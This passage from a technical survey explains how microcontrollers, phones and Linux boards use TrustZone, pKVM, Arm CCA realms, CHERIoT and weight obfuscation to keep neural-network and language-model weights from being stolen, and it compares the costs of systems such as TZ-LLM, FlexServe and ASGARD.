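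Two circuits determine which memory is secure. The chip manufacturer builds a fixed map into the implementation-defined attribution unit (IDAU). Secure-world software programs the security attribution unit (SAU) and can change its regions while the device runs. When the two units classify an address differently, the stricter classification applies. The SAU treats any address outside its regions as secure, so memory that a developer forgets to list is closed to the normal world.

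Suppose the weights are now in secure memory and the network library runs in the normal world. When the library tries to read a weight, the processor looks up the address in both units. Because the address is secure, the read causes a fault, even if the library has the highest normal-world privilege. If the address were non-secure, the access would go on to the normal world's MPU, since each world can have its own. Kiri and colleagues tried to read protected weights from normal-world code on the sensor, and the attempt caused a hardware fault.

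Their setup also uses the SAU to protect a block in the middle of normal RAM. The sensor's SAU has eight regions, and the secure firmware configures five of them at startup. One of these five opens all of the normal RAM. To hide the weights, secure code switches that region off and uses two others to open the RAM before and after the weights. The block between those two regions becomes secure by default.

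Code in the normal world requests a classification by calling secure code. It can do so only at entry points in memory marked "non-secure callable", and a jump to any other secure address fails. A typical call passes the address of an image and returns a label.

Because secure code can access both worlds, it must check every address that a caller supplies. For example, if a secure function copies a processed image back to the caller without checking the address supplied for the image, an attacker could supply the address of the weights and receive a copy of them. Arm processors have an instruction that secure code can use to test whether the normal world may access an address.

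### Privileged code can rewrite the rules

An attacker who controls the operating system can turn off the memory protection unit (MPU) or change its settings to allow access to the weights. Many small devices run all of their firmware as privileged code, so a flaw in any library gives the attacker the same power. In such firmware, the MPU can catch accidental reads but can't stop a deliberate attack.

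Machine-mode code normally ignores PMP rules, but it can lock a PMP entry so that the rule applies to machine mode too and no software can change it until the next reset. Locking suits a key that the device needs only during startup, since the startup code can use the key and then block all access to it. It suits weights less well, because an entry that blocks all reads would also stop the inference code, and one that allows reads would give machine-mode code access to the model.

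TrustZone-M deals with this problem more directly, because normal-world code can't change the Security Attribution Unit (SAU) at any privilege level. The protection still depends on the secure world's startup code, and a well-timed voltage fault can disrupt that code while it sets up the SAU regions.

### Filters for direct memory access

The MPU, PMP and SAU don't check DMA transfers. An attacker who controls a driver could use the DMA controller to copy the weights into an unprotected buffer or send them straight to a radio, even if the MPU blocked the driver from reading them directly.

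On a chip with only an MPU, the usual defense is to restrict which code can program the DMA controller. The controller's settings have memory addresses, so the MPU can block unprivileged code from accessing them. Drivers must then request each transfer from the operating system, which checks the source and destination. This defense fails if the attacker gains privileged access.

A filter on the bus, the wires that connect memory to the processor and other hardware, gives stronger protection. The sensor's chip has one called the Global TrustZone Controller. Every transfer carries a signal that marks it as secure-world or normal-world, and the filter blocks normal-world transfers to secure memory. The filter divides the chip's RAM into blocks of 256 bytes, so the full classifier would need 306 blocks and leave 128 bytes unused.

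The SAU and the bus filter have separate settings, and secure code must configure both. If it marks the weights as secure only in the SAU, normal-world code on the processor can't read them, but a normal-world DMA transfer still can. On RISC-V chips, PMP likewise checks only the processor's memory accesses, and a separate filter called IOPMP checks accesses by other hardware.

### The inference code has to read the weights

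The inference code has to read the weights for every classification, so no memory rule can keep them from it. If that code has a bug, an attacker may be able to make it reveal the weights. For example, a missing length check could make it return a label followed by several kilobytes of whatever comes next in memory. An MPU can limit the code to the weights, the input and a small output buffer, but it can't check whether the buffer holds a label or part of the model.

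Moving the inference code into the secure world can make its bugs more dangerous. Vakulenko reports that Arm recommends handling model decryption keys in the isolated environment. If the inference code runs there too, a flaw in it could expose the keys as well as the weights. Kiri and colleagues warn that such a flaw could also compromise other secure services, such as software updates.

They counted 34,865 lines of trusted code when the entire inference program ran in the secure world, most of them in CMSIS-NN, Arm's library of neural-network routines. Their own design, which runs the library in a temporarily sealed part of normal memory, added only 1,523 lines to the secure world. Line counts are a rough measure of risk, since a fixed-size matrix multiplication gives an attacker less to exploit than code that interprets messages. Even so, a team can review or formally verify 1,523 lines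 far more easily than 34,865.

Trusted Firmware-M, the open-source secure firmware that the sensor uses, can reduce the danger by isolating secure applications from one another with the secure world's MPU. A bug in the inference library would then expose the weights but not necessarily the keys. The developer has to turn on this isolation and find enough MPU regions for it. Even then, the most privileged secure code can still read everything.

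### The whole model in the secure world

The simplest way to use TrustZone-M is to put the entire model and its inference code in the secure world. On the sensor, the decrypted classifier doesn't fit there because its weights alone exceed the 64 KB of secure RAM by 12,672 bytes.

The boundary between the worlds is a firmware setting, so a developer could give the secure world more of the chip's 256 KB of RAM, but this soon leaves too little for the other software. Preliminary tests for SecureQNN, a research system for protecting small networks, ran two complete image classifiers in the secure world on the same model of board. One recognized ten kinds of object and used 55.51% of the board's RAM. The other detected whether a person was in the picture and used 69.43%, which left about 78 KB for everything else.

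A developer can also leave the weights unencrypted in secure flash and read them from there during inference, so that RAM holds little more than activations and other working data. This blocks normal-world software just as well, but someone who defeats the chip's readout protection gets the model in plaintext. Kiri and colleagues encrypt the secret weights to prevent this, so they need RAM for them. A developer who trusts the debug lock can skip encryption and fit a much larger model into the same chip.

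Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches in STML, which they described in *IP Protection in TinyML* in 2023. They used an STM32L562E-DK board with a Cortex-M33, 512 KB of flash and 256 KB of SRAM. Their seven test models recognized spoken keywords, unusual sounds, people and other objects, and took up 145 to 420 KB of flash and 11 to 120 KB of RAM. STML keeps whatever layers it can in internal flash and loads the others from an encrypted SD card.

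STML also moves the boundary between the worlds while the device runs. Whenever the processor switches worlds, the scheduler reprograms the SAU to give more SRAM to the side that needs it. If the secure world occupies *N* KB before the switch and can keep *C* KB afterward, the system must move max(*N* − *C*, 0) KB to the SD card. For example, with 110 KB in use and room for 80, it encrypts 30 KB and writes it to the card, then reads it back and decrypts it before inference continues. Before deployment, a program on a PC searches for the sequence of SRAM sizes that gives the shortest total delay.

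This design assumes the developer knows the workload in advance. Wang and colleagues tested it alongside up to three normal-world tasks, which blinked a light, kept a log and recorded audio. These tasks had priority over the model, so each interruption could force another exchange of memory.

When an entire model fit in the secure world, protection increased its running time by only 0.0026% on average. When a model was too large, a fixed, equal split of memory between the two worlds added 15%. STML's optimizations reduced the overhead by 40%, partly because Wang and colleagues changed the models, replacing some layers with less demanding ones and shrinking others while keeping accuracy above a set threshold. The same changes could also speed up a model on an unprotected device, so the 40% reduction doesn't measure the effect of memory management alone.

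Loading data in parallel with computation helped the most. Without it, the delay rose to 1.5 times its optimized value, although models that fit in internal flash gained nothing from it. As the 0.0026% figure shows, entering the secure world adds almost no overhead. Nearly all of the overhead comes from moving and decrypting data that doesn't fit in internal flash.

### Part of the model in the secure world

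A developer can save secure memory by protecting only some of a network's layers. SecureQNN, which Costa, Gomes and Pinto published in 2025, does this for quantized networks, whose weights are stored as small integers. The normal world runs the early layers and passes the resulting activations to the secure world, which runs the remaining layers and returns the answer. Each classification needs one switch into the secure world and one back, however many layers each world runs.

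SecureQNN's design keeps secret weights in protected flash storage and loads them into secure RAM one layer at a time. Its developers estimated that the secure world would need enough RAM for the largest secret layer plus a temporary buffer for the convolution, the operation that slides a small filter across an image. They chose to protect the end of the network, which is often smaller than the beginning and, in their view, reveals more about the classification task.

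Kiri and colleagues divided the sensor's classifier as SecureQNN does, making the last three layers secret. These layers contain 38.625 KB of weights, and the others contain 37.75 KB. Even if the device decrypted all the secret layers at once, they would fit in 64 KB of secure RAM with 25.375 KB to spare. Only the secret layers need a second copy, and the normal world can read the rest directly from flash.

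| Placement | Weights in secure RAM | Share of 64 KB | Weights that normal-world code can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classifier | 76.375 KB | 119% | None |
| Last three layers | 38.625 KB | 60% | 37.75 KB |

Saving this memory leaves almost half of the weights unprotected, so an attacker who controls the normal world can read them. Whether those weights are useful to the attacker depends on which layers the developer chose to protect.

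Splitting the model also does little to shrink the trusted code. The secure world still needs a version of the inference library to run its layers, and Kiri and colleagues say SecureQNN fails their goal of a small trusted base for this reason. They designed a competing system, but their objection applies to any split that runs layers in the secure world. A network's last layers may need fewer kinds of operation than the whole network, so a developer can remove some routines from the library, but the remaining code must still be correct.

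Either placement can also prevent the device from using an accelerator. Kiri and colleagues note that the normal world usually manages the small NPUs on microcontrollers. A layer that runs in the secure world may therefore have to use the slower main processor.

### Pointers that carry their own limits

An MPU has only a handful of regions, too few to protect separately each of the hundreds of buffers in even a small program. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, restricts individual pointers, the values that programs use to refer to memory. Each pointer becomes a "capability", which contains an address, the range it may access and the operations it allows. The hardware prevents software from forging a capability or widening its range.

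Microsoft adapted the design for small RISC-V chips as CHERIoT. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (2025) contrasts PMP, which sets permissions for a limited number of memory regions, with CHERIoT, which applies specific restrictions to each memory access. According to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), CHERIoT also has built-in support for temporal safety, which prevents a program from using a pointer to memory it has already released.

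On a CHERIoT chip, the firmware could give the inference code a read-only capability for the weights and give the network library none. If a bug made the inference code read past the end of its output buffer, the hardware would stop it, because the capability for that buffer doesn't cover the weights. An MPU would allow the same read, since the inference code has permission to access both areas. CHERIoT would not stop the inference code from copying the weights through its read-only capability if an attacker had rewritten it to do so.

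CHERIoT chips are only beginning to reach customers. In April 2025, lowRISC (2025), which develops open chip designs, expected the British company SCI Semiconductor to release its ICENI family commercially that year. The first ICENI chips appeared on a development board in March 2026, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), an announcement by one of the company's founders. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reported that by September the company had more than £2 million in orders and had raised £5 million to increase production. In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the chips. Engineers can try the design without waiting for ICENI by using Sonata, a board with a reprogrammable chip that runs an open-source CHERIoT processor.

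## Isolating a model on phones and Linux boards, including its accelerator

A phone or Linux board can run inference in its own process, and the MMU stops other apps from reading that process's memory. This protection ends once an attacker controls the kernel, because the kernel writes every process's page table. The attacker can add an entry that maps the weights into another process, and the MMU will then let that process read them.

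Attackers have many possible ways into the Linux kernel, which Android uses. According to *FlexServe*, it has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities.

Stronger isolation needs a check that the kernel cannot reconfigure. Arm chips can do this check in a controller in front of the memory, in a second set of page tables that a hypervisor manages, or in a table that assigns each small piece of memory to one of four worlds. In the examples below, DRAM holds 8 GB of Llama-3-8B weights, and an attacker who controls the kernel tries to read one page of them.

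### TrustZone's address-space controller

On phone-class chips, TrustZone relies on an address-space controller, a circuit between the rest of the chip and DRAM. It does the same job as the bus filter on the sensor's chip. The attacker can map the page of weights into a process, and the MMU will translate the address, but the controller rejects the access because it comes from the normal world.

The controller on Wang and colleagues' Orange Pi board can protect eight regions, each a contiguous range of physical addresses. It also checks DMA, and lets only devices marked as secure reach secure memory. A companion circuit blocks normal-world software from the control registers of secure devices, so the kernel can't use one of them to copy the weights out.

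These checks need no extra address translation, so they hardly slow other apps. But manufacturers usually fix the regions at startup, and Android cannot use the memory they reserve. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 32 MB as the typical size of secure memory. That is plenty for cryptographic keys but at most 0.4% of what the language model needs. Manufacturers also tend to leave the NPU in the normal world, where photo and camera apps use it.

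### A hypervisor's second-stage page tables

When a hypervisor runs Android or Linux as a guest, the MMU translates each address twice. The kernel's page table turns a program's virtual address into an intermediate address, and the hypervisor's table turns the intermediate address into a physical one. To protect the weights, the hypervisor removes their pages from the table it keeps for that guest. The attacker can still write anything into the kernel's table, but no intermediate address maps to the weights, so trying to read them causes a fault.

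This method works on single 4 KB pages anywhere in memory. It slows other software slightly, because the MMU must read both tables whenever the processor has no recent copy of a translation. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst on the Geekbench performance test. FlexServe reports a loss of 2.46% on a different set of benchmarks.

Second-stage page tables don't restrict DMA, so the hypervisor also has to control the IOMMU by blocking the kernel's access to the IOMMU's registers and page tables.

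Protected KVM (pKVM), the hypervisor behind Android's protected virtual machines, splits Linux's existing hypervisor in two. A small part, about 12,000 lines of code, runs at the hypervisor's privilege level, and a larger part stays in the ordinary kernel. Each page of memory has one owner: Android, a virtual machine or the hypervisor. Android still manages memory and can always take a page back from a virtual machine, but the hypervisor wipes the page first.

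pKVM requires an IOMMU in front of every device that can use DMA, so a chip with even one exception doesn't qualify. In the version that Moon and colleagues started from, pKVM assigned every device to Android, which left protected virtual machines without an NPU. The virtual machines also remain open to the secure world, which can read all normal-world memory, including the hypervisor's.

### Realms in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

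The Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), an Armv9 extension, adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. The realm world contains protected virtual machines called realms, and the root world contains the monitor, the most privileged program on the chip. A table records which world owns each granule of memory, typically 4 KB. After the MMU translates an address, a granule protection check compares the granule's owner with the world that requested access. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) gives the rules as follows.

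| Code running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the weights are in a realm, the attacker can't read them through the kernel because the kernel runs in the normal world. Unlike pKVM, CCA also keeps secure-world software out. This matters because attackers have repeatedly exploited flaws in TrustZone software, as Abdollahi and colleagues note.

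The granule check only separates the four worlds. A small program called the Realm Management Monitor separates realms from one another, using second-stage page tables. It can also produce an attestation report on a realm's initial contents and the device's firmware, which a developer's server can check before sending the weights.

Devices need the same check, and Arm's *Protecting AI with Confidential Computing* lists a matching extension for the SMMU. But blocking a device from a realm is simpler than giving the realm an accelerator. In 2025, Abdollahi and colleagues described device assignment as a planned addition to CCA. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protection for AI agents, reports that realm isolation covers the processor but does not by itself extend to the memory of a separate graphics chip. Research prototypes such as ACAI have connected accelerators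 to realms.

| | TrustZone controller | Second-stage tables with pKVM | CCA realms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | In front of DRAM | In the MMU, during translation | After translation, against a table of granule owners |
| Smallest protected unit | One contiguous region, with eight regions in all | One 4 KB page | One granule, typically 4 KB |
| Main cost | Memory that other apps lose, or time spent clearing a contiguous region | About 2% of other apps' speed on average | Unknown on real chips |
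| DMA | The same controller checks it | The hypervisor must also control the IOMMU | The SMMU needs a matching extension |
| Software outside the model's own environment that could read the weights | Monitor | Hypervisor, secure world and monitor | Realm Management Monitor and root-world monitor |

### What app developers can use today

Most app developers can rely only on ordinary processes to isolate a model. Linaro, which develops software for Arm chips, describes TrustZone's secure world as a single fixed domain that usually belongs to the platform vendor. Programs in the secure world need the vendor's signature, so an app from a store cannot install its own inference engine there. It can only call services the vendor has already installed, such as key storage.

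Protected virtual machines would suit app developers better because each machine runs its own software. But up to at least Android 15, only system and preinstalled apps could get permission to create them.

CCA depends on new chips. WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* describes it as optional in Armv9.2, so a recent Arm processor may not have it. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that mobile devices did not yet have hardware for confidential virtual machines, which include realms.

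A company that builds a product around a Linux board has more freedom because it chooses the chip and installs the system software. It can use TrustZone or pKVM if the chip has the required circuits and its maker lets customers replace the relevant firmware. TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD all took this approach, using development boards whose system software could be modified.

### A language model in TrustZone's secure world

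TZ-LLM runs the whole language model in the secure world. Wang and colleagues built it on an Orange Pi 5 Plus with 16 GB of memory, running OpenHarmony, an open-source phone operating system. They adapted llama.cpp, a widely used inference program, to run as a secure-world application.

The simplest design would take memory from Linux for each request, load the model, answer the request, and return the memory. With Llama-3-8B, this cold start takes 11.6 seconds.

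| Step | Time | What TZ-LLM does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the inference program, the model's metadata and the table for splitting text into tokens | 2.3 s | Restores a saved, encrypted copy of the finished setup |
| Allocate memory | Up to 4.2 s | Overlaps it with computation |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | About 4.2 s | Overlaps it with computation |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s | Overlaps it with computation |

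Computation takes additional time. A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Without the NPU, processing a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds. The NPU is 12.5 times as fast and would cut this to about 13 seconds, so a secure design needs the accelerator even more than it needs faster loading.

#### Why the memory must be contiguous

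Eight gigabytes is about two million pages. Linux normally puts a program's pages wherever there is room, and eight address ranges can't cover two million scattered pages without also covering other programs' data. The weights therefore need one long, unbroken stretch of physical memory.

Linux can set aside an area for such requests and let other programs use it in the meantime. When the secure world needs the area, Linux has to copy each page in use to another location, update the page table that refers to it and free the original. This copying accounts for the 4.2 seconds, and it takes longer when other apps have filled more of the memory.

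TZ-LLM enlarges the secure region one block at a time. Linux allocates the next block, which must directly follow the previous one, and reads encrypted weights into it while it is still normal memory. The secure world then extends its region over the block and decrypts the weights in place, which avoids a separate copy. The secure world's operating system checks the address of every new block, since a compromised Linux kernel could supply memory from somewhere else.

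After answering a request, the system releases blocks from the end of the region, so the remaining blocks stay contiguous. These hold the weights that the next request will need first. The KV cache and activations have a separate region because they grow and are freed on a different schedule.

#### Loading while computing

A language model uses its weights in the same order for every prompt, so the system always knows which ones to fetch next. While the NPU computes one layer, the storage drive can deliver a later layer and the processor can decrypt the one in between. However well the system arranges this work, the time to the first token cannot be shorter than the busiest of three sequences:

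T ≥ max(T_read, T_CPU, T_compute)

T_read is the total time spent reading storage. T_CPU is the total time for work on the ordinary processor cores, including allocation, decryption and some of the model's arithmetic. T_compute is the total time for the model's arithmetic on the processor and NPU together.

TZ-LLM prioritizes arithmetic that is ready to run, then loading whatever the model will need soonest. It also splits allocation and decryption into small pieces so urgent arithmetic can interrupt them. With a fifth of the weights already in memory and other programs competing for space, the time to the first token was within 9.9% of the theoretical minimum.

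TZ-LLM suits models that use all their weights for every token. With a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some groups of weights for each token, it would load groups it doesn't need.

#### A small driver that shares the NPU

The Linux driver for the board's NPU and the parts of Linux it depends on total more than 60,000 lines. Moving them into the secure world would greatly enlarge the trusted code. Switching the NPU between two complete drivers would also take 32 milliseconds each time, because each driver would have to set up the device again.

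Wang and colleagues left scheduling and power management in Linux and wrote a secure-world driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts jobs and handles their completion. The two drivers share the NPU as follows:

1. The secure driver prepares a job in secure memory and gives the Linux driver an empty "shadow" job to put in its queue.
2. When the shadow job's turn comes, the Linux driver hands over the NPU. The secure driver checks that the job is one it issued and that it comes in the right order.
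3. The secure driver blocks Linux from the NPU's control registers and redirects the NPU's interrupts to the secure world. It waits for any normal-world job to finish, and only then lets the NPU access secure memory.
4. The NPU runs the job. The secure driver then withdraws the access and returns the NPU to Linux.

The wait in step 3 is essential. If the NPU gained access to secure memory while a normal-world job was still running, that job could copy the weights into ordinary memory.

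The secure driver runs without special privileges, and the NPU can reach only the secure regions that belong to the model. A bug in the driver or the NPU should therefore not expose keys or other secure applications. The secure operating system needed only about 110 new lines of code.

#### What the protection costs

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.0 to 7.9 GB of weights on dialogues, chat summaries and phone-control tasks. Compared with an unprotected system that also loads the model from storage, TZ-LLM increased the average time to the first token by 5.2 to 28.3%. It slowed the generation of later tokens by 1.3 to 4.9%.

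The increase was largest for medium-length prompts, at 22.2 to 55.3% with 128 tokens, compared with 2.5 to 22.3% with 32 and 10.2 to 15.2% with 512. With a short prompt, the system spends most of its time reading storage and can allocate memory and decrypt while it reads. A long prompt keeps the NPU busy long enough for the same work to finish in the meantime. At 128 tokens, the CPU cores become the bottleneck, and allocation and decryption compete with the model's arithmetic for them.

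All these figures use an unprotected system that reloads its weights as the baseline. TZ-LLM takes up to 8.5 times as long to produce the first token as an unprotected model whose weights are already in memory. Much of that gap comes from freeing the memory between requests, which an unprotected phone might also do, but a user used to instant replies would still notice the delay.

Other apps slow down while Linux moves their memory pages. Geekbench scores fell by up to 6.7% while the model processed a prompt, but the effect was negligible while the model generated text or was idle.

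### FlexServe's page-by-page secure memory

FlexServe, from another team at the same institute in Shanghai, doesn't need a contiguous region of memory, so Linux doesn't have to move other programs' data to make room. Its inference program runs in the secure world, but the weights and KV cache stay in memory that TrustZone classifies as normal. A small monitor of about 4,500 lines of code hides these pages from Linux with second-stage page tables and removes them from the IOMMU's tables.

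On a NanoPC-T6 board with 16 GB of memory, half of it in use, FlexServe allocated 8 GB in 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for the contiguous method. The NPU switched between protected and ordinary use in 0.21 milliseconds.

FlexServe also shares the NPU differently. It reuses the full Linux driver but moves it into a sandbox, a separate set of second-stage tables, whenever the NPU handles protected work. Linux can't access the driver or the NPU's registers during that time. The NPU can reach only protected pages, so it can't copy the weights into ordinary memory. The driver might still carry over data that a compromised kernel planted earlier. The FlexServe paper argues from the design that this can't affect a protected job, because starting a job doesn't depend on the driver's earlier state. It doesn't report an attack test.

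#### Sharing memory with other apps

A phone has little memory to spare. A OnePlus 12 with 16 GB was using 8.83 GB immediately after startup. If the secure world permanently holds 8 GB of weights, other software slows down. In one test on the NanoPC-T6, a PostgreSQL database fell from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Releasing the memory after every answer delays the start of the next one.

In FlexServe, Linux sets how much memory to take back, and the secure inference program selects which pages to return. Returning pages of weights takes little work, because the system only has to overwrite them with zeros and can read them from storage again. Pages of the KV cache have no other copy, so the system encrypts them and writes them to storage before returning them. With this design, ordinary applications kept 97.2% of the performance they had without the model.

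#### How much faster it is

FlexServe's developers built two systems to compare it with. FlexServe produced the first token 10.05 times as fast on average as the one that ran the model in the secure world on ordinary processor cores. It was 2.44 times as fast as the other, which used the NPU and overlapped loading with computation, much like TZ-LLM. With no weights in memory beforehand, FlexServe was on average 1.85 times as fast as this NPU system, but that advantage almost disappeared when no other program was using much memory.

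The FlexServe evaluation did not include TZ-LLM itself, so the 2.44 figure does not measure FlexServe's advantage over it. Wang and colleagues had considered second-stage tables and rejected them. In their tests, four processor threads could clear contiguous memory at 3.8 GB per second, while storage delivered the weights at only 2 GB per second, so memory could be cleared during the read without adding to the loading time. On FlexServe's board, however, reading 8 GB took 3.27 seconds, about half as long as clearing the same amount of contiguous memory.

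Wang and colleagues also objected that second-stage tables slow other apps continuously, whereas clearing memory slows them only briefly. To address this, FlexServe switches the tables off when the model has been idle for a while. Restoring them takes about 3 milliseconds, including a check that nobody has altered the monitor. But the protected pages are exposed without the tables, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, a system has to clear those pages before switching the tables off. The next request then needs a full reload. FlexServe's approach looks better for a phone with crowded memory and frequent requests, and TZ-LLM's for one that uses its model rarely.

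In token generation the two are similar. FlexServe was 3.01% slower on average than an unprotected system, with a range of 0.57 to 6.29%.

FlexServe could not add its optimizations to the NPU vendor's language-model software, which is closed-source, so it relied on a community project that had worked out how to control the NPU directly. A phone maker could ask its supplier for the source code, but a smaller company might not be able to get it.

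### A virtual machine with its own accelerator

ASGARD puts the model in a pKVM virtual machine that runs a reduced version of Linux, so the vendor's NPU driver and inference library work there unmodified. Moon and colleagues tested it on a Rockchip RK3588S chip with Android 13.

The virtual machine starts without a model. It proves its identity to the developer's server by attestation, receives the model over an encrypted connection and later encrypts it for storage with a key that belongs to that virtual machine.

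To use the accelerator, the virtual machine requests it from the hypervisor, which grants the request only if no other virtual machine has the NPU. The hypervisor then maps the NPU's control registers into the virtual machine and removes them from Android. It also sets the IOMMUs so that the NPU is the only device that can read the virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor resets the NPU at each change of user so that no weights remain in its registers. Moon and colleagues also disabled the NPU's optional internal SRAM for the same reason.

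These functions added about 2,200 lines to the hypervisor, nearly all of them for the IOMMU. Moon and colleagues left the IOMMU's power and clock controls in Android, which kept several thousand more lines out of the hypervisor. That is safe on this chip because the NPU and its IOMMU share a power supply, so an attacker can't turn off the IOMMU and leave the NPU running. An engineer would have to check that this holds on any other chip.

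#### Interruptions during inference

Inference with MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, took 2.01% longer under ASGARD than without protection. This figure excludes the time to pass the image into the virtual machine and the answer out, so the slowdown in an app would be somewhat larger.

Interrupts were a problem for other models. When the NPU reaches an operation it doesn't support, it interrupts the processor, which has to perform the operation instead. Android receives the interrupt first and forwards it to the virtual machine, which took 3.7 times as long as delivering it to an ordinary driver. One text-generation model needed 38 exits from the virtual machine per run and was 33.88% slower than without protection.

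Moon and colleagues reduced exits by regrouping the model's operations. If several unsupported operations don't depend on one another, the processor can do them all after a single interrupt. This cut the text model's exits to 20 and its slowdown to 3.26%. Across six models, protected inference with regrouping ranged from 6.07% slower to 1.36% faster than unprotected inference. Regrouping could speed up an unprotected model too, so the faster result doesn't mean that protection saves time.

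All six models in ASGARD's tests were small, and the virtual machine had only 512 MB of memory. So the tests don't show how ASGARD would handle an 8 GB language model, which would take half of a typical phone's memory away from Android. The FlexServe paper adds that a virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system, and that its second-stage page tables slow other apps even while the model is idle.

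### CCA on a simulator

Abdollahi and colleagues had no chip with CCA available in April 2025, so they ran eight models in a realm on Arm's official simulator and counted the instructions the simulated processor executed. The models ranged from a 9 MB image classifier to TinyLlama, a language model of about 1.2 GB. Running them in the realm took 17 to 22% more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. For example, one request to the language model GPT-2 took 13.1 billion instructions in the realm and 10.7 billion in the ordinary virtual machine.

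Much of the increase comes from timer interrupts. Each one forces the processor to leave the realm, and the Realm Management Monitor has to handle the exit before the ordinary hypervisor can. Moving data in and out of the realm also added overhead, more than doubling the instruction count for some outputs, but it accounted for little of the total.

The 22% figure can't be compared with the overheads of TZ-LLM or ASGARD. It is based on instruction counts rather than running times. The simulator doesn't reproduce the delays of real caches and memory, which is why Abdollahi and colleagues call their results preliminary. The comparison with an ordinary virtual machine also leaves out the overhead of virtualization itself, and the models ran without an NPU.

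The study also tested protection against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Hiding the weights in a realm and returning only labels lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 8.3 percentage points across two image classifiers. The attack often still worked because the attacker could learn from the labels. In one case, its success rate fell from 91.9% to 85.8%.

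GuaranTEE, which Siby and colleagues published in 2024, introduced the requirement that a realm attest to the developer's server before it receives the model. Abdollahi and colleagues later adopted this requirement. GuaranTEE also ran on Arm's simulator, with a single small model.

### Attacks these designs leave out

TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD do not defend against physical attacks on DRAM. CCA can encrypt realm memory, but Abdollahi and colleagues also left physical attacks out of their study. All four studies exclude side channels, although two describe what an attacker could observe. TZ-LLM exposes the size of each block of weights and the duration of each NPU job to Linux, and ASGARD exposes the NPU's interrupts to Android. Both teams expect these signals to reveal a model's structure but not its weights.

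Prompts and images are less protected than the weights because they usually come from an ordinary app, where a compromised kernel can read them before they reach the secure world or the virtual machine. The kernel can also read the answers when they return to the app. FlexServe can protect both the inputs and the answers if the request comes from another secure-world program, but few apps could work that way.

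The protected environment can also have flaws. TZ-LLM and FlexServe depend on the secure world's operating system, and ASGARD depends on a whole Linux kernel inside the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues cut that kernel from 17.5 to 7.9 MB by removing features that inference doesn't need, such as networking and debugging. *RealmEye* (2026), a study of monitoring software for realms, describes the danger in a cloud server, where an attacker who breaks into a realm through a network service or a compromised software component can send out the weights. CCA does not block this, because the attacker's code is running in the realm that owns the memory.

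## Keeping only part of a model in protected memory

On many devices, the TEE is too small for the model or cannot use the accelerator. Designers therefore split the model, keeping one part in the TEE and running the rest in ordinary memory, where the device's owner can read it. They choose the protected part so that the rest should be useless to a thief without it.

A design can either partition the model or obfuscate its weights. Partitioning keeps selected layers or tensors (arrays of weights) inside the TEE and leaves the others outside unchanged. Obfuscation places all or most of the weights outside in altered form. The accelerator computes with the altered weights, and the TEE corrects the result.

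Many private models begin as a public pretrained model that a company fine-tunes, or trains further, on its own data. A thief can download the same public model, which is already similar to the private one. Researchers therefore measure a split against two baselines. In the black-box baseline, the thief ignores the exposed weights and trains the public model on a small set of examples, often labeled by querying the device. In the white-box baseline, he has every private weight. A split works if the exposed weights give the thief no advantage over the black-box baseline.

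### A small example of disguise and recovery

A network layer multiplies a row of inputs by a matrix of weights. Take the input x = (1, 2) and a matrix with two columns, (3, 2) and (1, 4). The correct output is 1×3 + 2×2 = 7 for the first column and 1×1 + 2×4 = 9 for the second. The TEE can have an untrusted accelerator do this work as follows:

1. The TEE multiplies the columns by secret scales, 2 and 3, which gives (6, 4) and (3, 12).
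2. It adds a secret mask, v = (2, −2), once to the first column and twice to the second. The columns become (8, 2) and (7, 8).
3. It swaps the columns and sends (7, 8) and (8, 2) outside.
4. The accelerator multiplies them by x and returns 23 and 12.
5. The TEE swaps these back to 12 and 23. It calculates the mask's effect, 1×2 + 2×(−2) = −2, and subtracts it once from 12 and twice from 23, which leaves 14 and 27. Dividing by the scales gives 7 and 9.

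In a layer with 768 rows and 768 columns, the accelerator does 589,824 multiplications for each input row, and the TEE needs only about 2,300 operations to correct the result. A mask with a different random number for every weight would hide far more, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing it would take the TEE as much work as running the layer itself. Disguises that need little computation in the TEE therefore use masks with a simple structure, which an attacker can look for.

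Systems that hide a layer's inputs have the same problem. They add random noise to the inputs and later subtract its effect. Calculating that effect for fresh noise takes a lot of computation, so some systems store a small set of noise vectors with their effects and mix these for each request. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies this as a fundamental flaw, because the mixtures are not truly random. If the TEE stores ten vectors, every mixture is a combination of the same ten.

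### Early splits and the public model

DarkneTZ (2020) kept a network's last layers in TrustZone and left the earlier ones exposed. SecureQNN later did the same on microcontrollers. ShadowNet (2023) protected the whole network by sending disguised convolution weights to the GPU and running the other operations in the TEE. Its masks needed constant refreshing, and *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this added 160% to MobileNet's running time and 150% to ResNet's on a phone-class board.

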